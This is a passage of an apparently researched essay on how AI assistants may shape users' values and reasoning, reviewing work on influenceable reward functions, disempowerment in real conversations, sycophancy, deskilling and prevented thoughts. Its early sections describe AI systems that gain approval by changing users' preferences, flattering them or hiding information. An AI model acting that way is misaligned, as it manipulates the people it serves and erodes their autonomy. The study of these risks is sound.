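Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of an AI system's choices, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function that scores what happens. They replace the fixed function with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The system's actions can change $\theta$. In the example above, $R_\theta(B)$ is 3 before the influence and 10 after it. They call a situation normatively ambiguous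 if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who at first hates being shown conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as he has them gains by exposing him, because the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which the person's reward function can change only once. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing the change.

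The obvious response is to specify whose judgement the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each:

| Whose judgement the system serves | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to convert Bob |
| The person at the end | Ignores what every earlier self wanted |
| The person at the start | Can lock in her first preferences, however poor |
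| The person as she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her develop any better than that |
| The person at each moment, with any effect on her development forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Makes the system less capable and still permits clickbait |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
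| Every version she could become, with none worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can entrench them or cause them to change, although this approach looks safest because the system seems to gain nothing by changing the person. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them, even if he later begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues illustrate how such a system can cause change with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he is miserable.

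Shorter planning doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead won't plan a campaign over ten conversations, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would account for that loss.

According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary preference training comes close to serving the preferences a person has at the end of an interaction, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative, or hiding information. But when raters score single answers, a model has little opportunity to learn a strategy that takes fifteen conversations to work. Training on whether users come back next month would provide that opportunity, so it is more worrying.

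The theory's examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change. The theory also can't directly represent wishes about one's own preferences, such as "I'd like to enjoy opera, but don't make me enjoy gambling". Frankfurt's test depends on such wishes, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that including them might better capture which influence is legitimate.

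*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* predicts that AI systems built only to serve human intentions will gradually reduce people's options. In its simulation, a human-like agent repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good in the long run. The actions' values drift at random, while an AI recommends one action and slightly raises its value, with 1/200 of the force of the random fluctuations. After 10,000 steps, the agent effectively has one choice left. A steady push adds up in proportion to time, while random fluctuations partly cancel and typically grow only with the square root of time. Over 10,000 steps, a steady push of that size would therefore add up to 50 typical fluctuations, which is no longer negligible compared with about 100 from the random drift. The simulation shows that small nudges can accumulate, but its agent has no friends, no memory of its earlier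 preferences and nothing that pulls it back. One commenter replied that people value having good options, so an AI that had really learned human values would preserve them. The reply on the paper's behalf was that agency needs separate protection, because a system that trades many goals against one another will keep sacrificing it.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in real use. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that:

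1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are inauthentic to her values;
3. her actions are misaligned with her values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. Or he might know the facts, but the conversation might pressure him, without his noticing, into putting economic needs before the environment, or the reverse. Or he might want to save the forest but be short of time, and ask the assistant to write a public comment, which turns out not to express his position.

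Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes what the patient understands about their own health. The doctor actually disempowers the patient only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interests.

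The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard because it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one.

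Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. If people had 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day, that rate would amount to 76,000 a day. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

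Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. In conversations flagged for value judgements, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and the assistant told them who was toxic or what they deserved. Sharma and colleagues would have preferred it to help users work out what they themselves thought.

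They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people had sent a message that the assistant drafted and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements. But their method could detect it only if users recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so it would miss someone like Hanna, who is content with the values an assistant gave her.

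Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 further conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had above-average approval. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs. It was well below average where they had made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to their values, since users often expressed regret in those conversations. So users do give lower ratings for some harms, but mainly for those they notice before rating.

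In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so an increase in people discussing personal subjects does not fully explain the change. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took months. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have been rating it. As models make fewer plain mistakes, users also have fewer to rate, which would raise the share of troubling conversations even if their number stayed the same.

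In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each and used a standard preference model to select the highest-rated ones. This didn't much change the proportion of disempowering answers. The result gives some reassurance about training, because a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness didn't favour such answers as users apparently did, though it didn't select against them either.

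All this evidence comes from one company's product, Anthropic's Claude, and two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. They had data that outsiders lack, and they published their prompts so that other developers can repeat the analysis. The study is observational, so it can't show that Claude caused anyone's distorted belief. It also treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow one person's values over a year, as a case like Hanna's would require.

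### Sycophancy experiments

Talking to an AI that agrees with them can make people more convinced that they are right, at least over short periods. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted that AI more.

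Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their assigned AI every other day. By the end, participants with a sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral AI. This measure was exploratory and the difference is small. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people and felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group. If the difference in satisfaction is real, it could be a first step towards the adaptive preference in Hanna's case, since participants presumably had the same friends but found them less rewarding.

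In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But other participants, when asked what they wanted from people and from AI, had put much more weight on emotional support from people. What people choose in the moment may therefore differ from what they would endorse on reflection, and Frankfurt's test can detect this difference.

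*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides some evidence against large effects on opinions. Two hundred people discussed three policy topics with GPT-5.4-mini, which was told to be objective, softly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or was given no special instructions. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the version given no special instructions.

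These experiments mostly study sycophancy, which wins approval in a different way from the A and B example. A sycophantic model gives the judge what she already likes, so it would provide A and praise her taste. This tends to entrench people's values, whereas raising B to 10 would replace them. Entrenchment harms someone who would otherwise have learned from a disagreement. But none of these studies shows an assistant giving people new values because the new ones were easier to satisfy.

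Developers have some ways to reduce sycophancy. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google trained models on artificial examples in which a user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true, and the models became less likely to echo users' opinions on new questions. Naveed and Fain cite newer attempts that use targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or direct changes to a model's internal activity. In their own tests, instructions alone made a large difference. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, a model instructed to be objective ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% without special instructions and 8.7% when instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

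Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, which gives companies a reason not to offer it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had trained the update with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened a check on sycophancy. However, Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked only the tone. If so, developers could keep the accuracy and make the disagreement friendlier.

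### Parents, schools and advertising

People's values always come partly from others. Parents teach children to share, schools teach them to be punctual, and advertisers make people want things they had never heard of. Carroll and colleagues give political campaigns, therapy and government nudge units as other examples, and a commenter on *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* thought that cities, religion and mass media deplete agency too. So objecting when an AI assistant shapes people's values can seem arbitrary.

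This objection succeeds against the view that a value isn't a person's own if something outside her caused it, because by that standard nobody has values of their own. Hanna's belief at nineteen presumably came from her family, and it doesn't deserve priority just because it came first. Sharma and colleagues likewise accept that it is appropriate for children to defer to their parents, and they consider deference a problem only when it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that don't fit a person's values.

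But people don't approve of everything that parents and advertisers do. Most would distinguish a father who explains why cruelty is wrong from one who stops speaking to his daughter until she agrees with him. We can apply Christman's test to both by asking whether the daughter, once grown, would object if she saw clearly how her father had shaped her values. An assistant that changes a user's values by giving her reasons she can answer would pass as easily as the first father. It might also give someone who grew up in a closed sect her first chance to hear another view, and her values could become more her own as a result.

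Assistants also differ from parents in that they can be retrained to be more agreeable when they displease people. A mother who tells her son that he started the fight loses his approval for the evening, but nobody retrains her. Advertising is more like an assistant, since agencies keep whatever sells, but few people turn to advertisements for advice on personal decisions such as whether to leave their husband. A child also hears parents, teachers and friends contradict one another, while an assistant that adapts to its user may give that user less to disagree with.

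Medicine has had to deal with a similar imbalance between adviser and advised, and Sharma and colleagues point to doctors' ethical training and the principle of patient autonomy. For AI, they suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. A developer could ask users months later whether they still stand by a decision. That would identify many of the people who sent a message and regretted it, though not Hanna, who would say that she stands by hers. It would also move training closer to serving the person the user has become, and so reward an assistant for changing users until they approve of the decision.

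## Handing reasoning over to AI

An AI assistant could leave Hanna's values unchanged and still make her less able to act on them. If it has always done her reasoning for her, she may know what she wants but be unable to work out how to get it or judge whether the assistant's plan is good. Most cognitive offloading doesn't lead to this. The risk depends on what the person could do before offloading and what she still practises.

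### Keeping a skill, losing it and never acquiring it

A programmer who has an assistant write routine code that she could write herself in an afternoon is using a tool and keeping her skill. A doctor who used to spot growths unaided and now misses them without AI has lost a skill. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can get worse at diagnosing without it. In the version where the assistant outlined all of Hanna's essays from the age of seven, she never learned to plan one.

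They may all produce equally good work while the AI is available. Yao (2026) makes this point about programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. One who uses AI instead of practising and one who uses it to practise better can submit the same program but differ in what they have learned. Taking the AI away for a day would show that the programmer still has her skill and that the doctor and Hanna don't have theirs. Somebody would also need to know what each could do before to tell that the doctor lost her skill while Hanna never had any.

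### How reliance can grow

Suppose Hanna's first job involves writing grant applications, which take her four hours on her own and one hour with an AI assistant. The assistant's drafts are usually good and require almost no effort from her. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) uses behaviourist psychology to explain why relying on the assistant can become a habit. People tend to repeat what rewards them, and speed, fluent text and saved effort are immediate rewards.

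So she practises less. She no longer discovers for herself that a budget doesn't match the plan, or works out how to fix it. After a year, she knows less of what she needs to judge a draft, and writing an application alone takes her six hours. The assistant hasn't improved, but it now saves her five hours instead of three, so she has more reason to use it than when she started.

Hanna's results may not reveal any of this. Suppose the assistant at first makes a serious mistake in 5% of drafts and she catches 80% of those mistakes, so 1 application in 100 goes out with a serious mistake. A year later, a better model makes serious mistakes in 1% of drafts, but she no longer catches any. The rate is still 1 application in 100, so her employer would see no difference.

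This sequence isn't inevitable. Hanna might write every fourth application alone, or have a manager who makes her defend each line of the budget. Experiments so far have mostly tested single steps over a few hours or weeks, so the idea that the steps reinforce one another over years is still largely a prediction.

### Tests after the AI is taken away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. The students came from about fifty classrooms in one Turkish school and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with GPT Base, a GPT-4 tool that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had extra instructions to protect learning, and a control group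 had no AI.

Access to the chatbot GPT Base raised students' practice grades by 48%. But on a later test without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had access. Bastani and colleagues think students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The test covered the topics they had just practised, so the lower grades show that they learned less of the new material, not that they forgot mathematics they already knew. The result is therefore evidence about skill formation more than deskilling, although it can't show whether the students would have caught up later.

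Adults who already know their trade can also learn less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked, and half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

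Programmers who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without one averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, and some members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

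Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How the programmers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
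| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people who asked about concepts or explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. This suggests that the assistant did little harm to people who used it to understand the task. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

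The experiment may overstate how much people delegate when they want to learn, since Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible. It may also understate the harm from newer tools. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents that do the work without needing many questions, because composing a question makes people think about the problem.

### Why a learner may not notice

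Hanna has no earlier ability to compare with, so how little she can do alone will seem normal to her. Finishing good work with an assistant may even convince her that she is learning. Students who used AI in the mathematics trial, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The programmers judged their own learning more accurately. Those who had worked without AI rated their learning higher than the AI group rated theirs, and they had in fact learned more. But most of them had years of experience and knew what it was like to learn a new library, while a child writing her first essays has no similar experience to compare with.

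Comparing a child who uses AI with children who don't would help only if the other children really avoid it, which is hard to ensure even in a paid experiment. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

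### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave studied how people reason while AI is available, rather than what they can do once it no longer is. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person keeps reasoning about the task, from "cognitive surrender", in which the person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Using a calculator for one step of a budget would be offloading. Hanna would be surrendering if she asked an AI whether she could afford the café and accepted the reply without checking it.

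In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the participants, 121 worked without AI and 238 could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed GPT-4o to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

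People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. People with access were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although the AI was wrong about half the time.

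Following the AI wasn't necessarily a bad policy. If people kept behaving as they did in the experiment, access to the AI would raise their average score whenever it was right on more than about 36% of puzzles. Shaw and Nave had to tell GPT-4o to get puzzles wrong, so anyone used to its normal answers had some reason to trust it. They accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. It is worrying, though, that people seldom noticed when the AI was wrong.

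People who accept an AI's wrong answer haven't necessarily lost the ability to check it, and some could have noticed the error if they had tried. In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Even with money and feedback, though, they accepted most of the wrong answers.

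Shaw and Nave call AI "System 3", alongside intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they believe System 3 influences decisions today as much as the other two do. Their experiments don't support a claim that broad, since they gave participants short puzzles with an assistant built into the page.

### Essay writing and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, looked for signs of reduced thinking in people's brain activity. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither, and everyone kept the same method for three sessions. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided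 and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

*PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool to help people reflect on their use of AI, summarises a study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues. Participants who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt", a term which suggests that saving effort now has drawbacks later.

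Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, dispute how much the data can show. They estimate that the design needed about 159 participants, and some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests. Without correction, chance alone would produce about 50 significant results at the usual 5% threshold, and the preprint doesn't make clear how consistently the researchers corrected for this. It also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

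Weaker connectivity also needn't mean less thinking. Stanković and colleagues suggest it could reflect shifting attention, a change of strategy or low motivation. They also point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tool, which doesn't fit the idea that more outside help creates more cognitive debt. It's hard to quote a sentence you didn't write, so the ChatGPT users' poor recall may show only that they wrote less of their essays, not that they had become worse at writing.

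*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (Georgiou, 2025) found a similar difference in self-reports. Students randomly assigned to write an argument with ChatGPT reported less mental engagement than those who wrote without it. A test that people take without AI is more informative about lost ability than either this study or the EEG experiment.

### When AI help improved learning

The 17% drop in the mathematics trial was among students who used GPT Base. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* explains that GPT Tutor gave hints without giving the answer. GPT Tutor raised practice performance by 127%, and its safeguards largely prevented the later drop. Its users did about as well on the test as students who had practised without AI, but not measurably better, so practice scores are a poor guide to learning with AI.

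Other trials have found that AI can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people studying algebra or statistics to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups wasn't significant. Improving on no help is easier than improving on a good teacher, but the result shows that AI can help people learn, not just finish exercises.

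These trials limited the AI to giving hints, which left more of the work to the learner. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students that went further by prohibiting supplied answers and emphasising strategy and reflection. The programme supported students in managing their own learning. Yan and Gašević cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less often when they have to explain or justify a decision before accepting its advice, though they find this less convenient.

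A motivated student can get some of these benefits from an ordinary chatbot by asking for an explanation instead of an answer, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. But she has to keep choosing the slower way, whereas GPT Tutor's designer has made that choice for her.

### Evidence over months and years

Hardly any of this evidence shows what happens after years of use. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and later supervised tests showed a lasting drop in retention. This resembles the step in Hanna's case where people practice less and their skill then declines. But the students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and other things about their schooling may have changed over the decade.

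Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so Yao linked its users to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude people who use it instead of practising. If so, at least some people are still developing high-level skill, and supervised tests can identify them. But competitive programmers practise because they want to be good at programming, and most pupils don't have that kind of motivation for their homework.

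*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found that the effects did not differ significantly with how long students were taught with AI. This is mildly reassuring, though a course is much shorter than a childhood spent using AI.

### Writing, calculators and the extended mind

People have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing. The king predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. He was partly right, since few people today could recite an epic. But writing also let people compare texts, follow long proofs and learn from strangers, and hardly anyone would give that up to regain the memory. Calculators similarly took over long division without preventing engineers from building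 bridges.

"The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives a philosophical argument for going further. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, another visitor, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. If a reliable tool can be part of the thinker, then testing Hanna without her assistant is like testing Otto without his notebook, and her low score would show only the effect of removing part of her mind.

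Clark and Chalmers say the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because he consults it regularly, can get at it easily and trusts its contents automatically. They tentatively add a fourth condition, that he consciously endorsed the contents in the past, which Otto meets because he chose what to write down. An assistant that Hanna uses all day could meet the first three, though the automatic trust looks a lot like what Shaw and Nave call surrender. It would fail the fourth, because its answers are new to her and she never endorsed the reasoning she now relies on.

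Some tools produced reasoning before LLMs did, so one reply to the objection, that earlier tools only stored or retrieved information, isn't quite true. A calculator, for example, works out the answer to a division rather than looking it up. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules to facts, reached conclusions and explained them to the user. People have also always got reasoning from lawyers, doctors and priests.

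People have to do more of the task themselves with a calculator than with an LLM. Someone using a calculator decides what to divide by what, and can usually tell if the result is absurd. An LLM can take a vague problem, choose the method, carry it out and assess the result. Someone who hands over all of that stops practising the skills they would need to notice a mistake. A lawyer can also take over all of a client's legal reasoning, but an LLM can do the same for the client's budgeting, essays and family quarrels. So LLMs differ from older tools mainly in how many kinds of reasoning a person can hand over completely. People can also use an LLM more like a calculator, by setting up the problem themselves and checking the result.

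Hila focuses on understanding instead. A person has reflective knowledge when she holds a true belief and can grasp good reasons for it. Hila argues that LLMs reliably pass on information without having such reasons, so people who settle for their answers have less incentive to understand. Hila allows for the fact that people already take most things on trust, including how their medicines work. On this view, people who can't assess the reasons should assess the source, and the duty to understand applies within a person's own field. By that standard, Hanna can trust an assistant about her fridge, but a pharmacist shouldn't trust it about drug interactions without knowing why it's right. A further question is what happens to a society's shared knowledge if pharmacists stop understanding the answers they rely on.

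The extended mind view also gives people who find it comforting a reason to worry. Otto controls his notebook, but a developer can change overnight how an assistant answers. If the assistant is part of Hanna's mind, the developer can alter part of her mind without asking her, and a slanted update would be more like tampering with her memory than giving her bad advice.

The objection does show that a drop in unaided performance is not always a harm. If a tool is dependable and its mistakes are easy to spot, losing the skill it replaces may do little harm. The objection is weaker where only someone with the skill can tell whether the tool is right, which is why Anthropic says that programmers will still need to catch errors and oversee AI as it writes more of their code. It is also weaker for children than for adults. Otto could draw on decades of experience to decide which facts were worth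 writing down. A child who has always had an assistant may not have learned enough to decide what to ask it, and some questions may never occur to her.

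## Preventing thoughts from forming

To say that something prevented a thought is to make a counterfactual claim. When a thought never occurs to Hanna, her assistant, school or government prevented it only if she would have had the thought had they behaved differently. She can't remember the missing thought, because it never occurred to her.

Lukes (2021) argues in *Power*, a work of political theory first published in 1974, that anyone who claims a person was prevented from forming a thought must give grounds for expecting that she would otherwise have thought differently, and must identify the mechanism that stopped her. His example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring cities in Indiana with equal pollution and similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean up its air in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. US Steel had built and dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago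 had several steel companies. Crenson argues that US Steel's reputation for power kept people in Gary from raising the issue, although the company itself did almost nothing on the issue. East Chicago indicates what Gary's residents would otherwise have demanded, and the company's reputation is the mechanism. The study is better evidence about demands people didn't make than about thoughts they didn't have, but researchers could use the same method to compare similar schools that adopt an AI tutor at different times.

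They would need to choose the comparison carefully. If Hanna switched to a rival assistant with the same gaps, she still wouldn't have the thought, so it would look as if neither assistant had prevented it.

A thought may fail to form because a person lacks the concepts or facts for it, because a suggestion arrives before she starts thinking, or because she has no reason to start.

### Missing concepts and facts

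The appendix to George Orwell's *1984* (1949) describes Newspeak, a language that a totalitarian party designs to make dissenting thoughts impossible, "at least so far as thought is dependent on words". The party keeps the word "free", but people can use it only in sentences such as "This dog is free from lice". It replaces all the words for liberty and equality with a single word, "crimethink", so that people can condemn these ideas without being able to tell them apart. A speaker can still say that Big Brother is bad, but has no words to defend the claim.

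Languages can also have gaps that no censor planned. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, recounts an example made famous by the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because her boss kept making unwanted sexual advances. The term "sexual harassment" didn't exist yet, so when she applied for unemployment insurance she said she had left for "personal reasons", and the authorities turned her down. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little say in shaping shared concepts. Wood knew that she couldn't stay in her job, but she couldn't easily think of her boss's behaviour as an instance of something that also happened to other women and for which an employer might have to answer.

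Falbo argues that a concept people already have can also keep them from applying a better one. When a court convicted a star student swimmer of sexual assault, the image of a "golden boy" made it harder for some people to see him as a rapist, though they knew what a rapist was. An AI assistant could have a similar effect by accident. Suppose Hanna describes a vague unease about her job and the assistant suggests burnout. The label fits well enough that she stops looking for a better one. If her problem is new and unnamed, a model trained on existing text will tend to offer the nearest familiar concept.

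But an assistant can also fill such gaps. Someone in Wood's position today could describe what happened and learn within seconds that it has a name and may be illegal. When a concept exists but hasn't reached the person who needs it, AI probably makes far more thoughts possible than it prevents. The risk is greater for concepts that nobody has invented yet.

A government can also withhold facts on purpose. In January 2025, Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had refused 85% of 1,360 questions on politically sensitive subjects. Promptfoo chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so the figure doesn't show how often the model refuses ordinary users. Users can also tell from a refusal that the subject is sensitive, which may make them curious. An answer that left out the sensitive facts would be harder to detect and would probably prevent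 more thoughts.

### Suggestions that arrive first

Suppose Hanna has to give a speech at her grandmother's eightieth birthday. Before she has thought about what to say, her AI assistant offers three openings, and she picks one about a lifetime of hard work. With ten minutes to herself, she would have remembered the summer her grandmother taught her to swim. She had the memory and the words to describe it, but she never tried to recall it.

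Experiments provide direct evidence of this effect over short periods. In "Design Fixation" (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers design problems and showed some of them an example solution first. Those engineers tended to copy its features, including flaws they had been told to avoid. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found a similar effect with AI in "The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking" (2024). They asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. People who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those who worked without help, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. This fits the finding in *Reactive Writers* that people with an opinionated assistant responded to its ideas instead of searching their own memory.

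In these experiments, the people who worked without the example or the AI show roughly what the others would otherwise have come up with. This provides the comparison Lukes demands. But a single session can't show that anyone lost an idea for good. Hanna, for instance, may remember the swimming lessons on the way home. She could protect herself by making a few notes before opening the assistant.

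This is harder with an assistant that doesn't wait to be asked. If it drafts a reply before a user has read the email, she loses the chance to form her own reaction first. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that human supervision can become a rubber stamp when a machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation. A company could exploit this without hiding any facts. For example, a phone company's assistant might always ask customers which of three contracts they want, but never whether they need a new one.

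### Grievances that never arise

Lukes is best known for arguing that power can keep people from having grievances at all. It can shape what they perceive and want until they accept their place, because they can't imagine an alternative, think it natural, or believe that God intended it. Lukes (2012) adds that this power can be unintentional and hidden even from those who hold it. A person under it has no motive to object, even if she has every concept she needs to do so.

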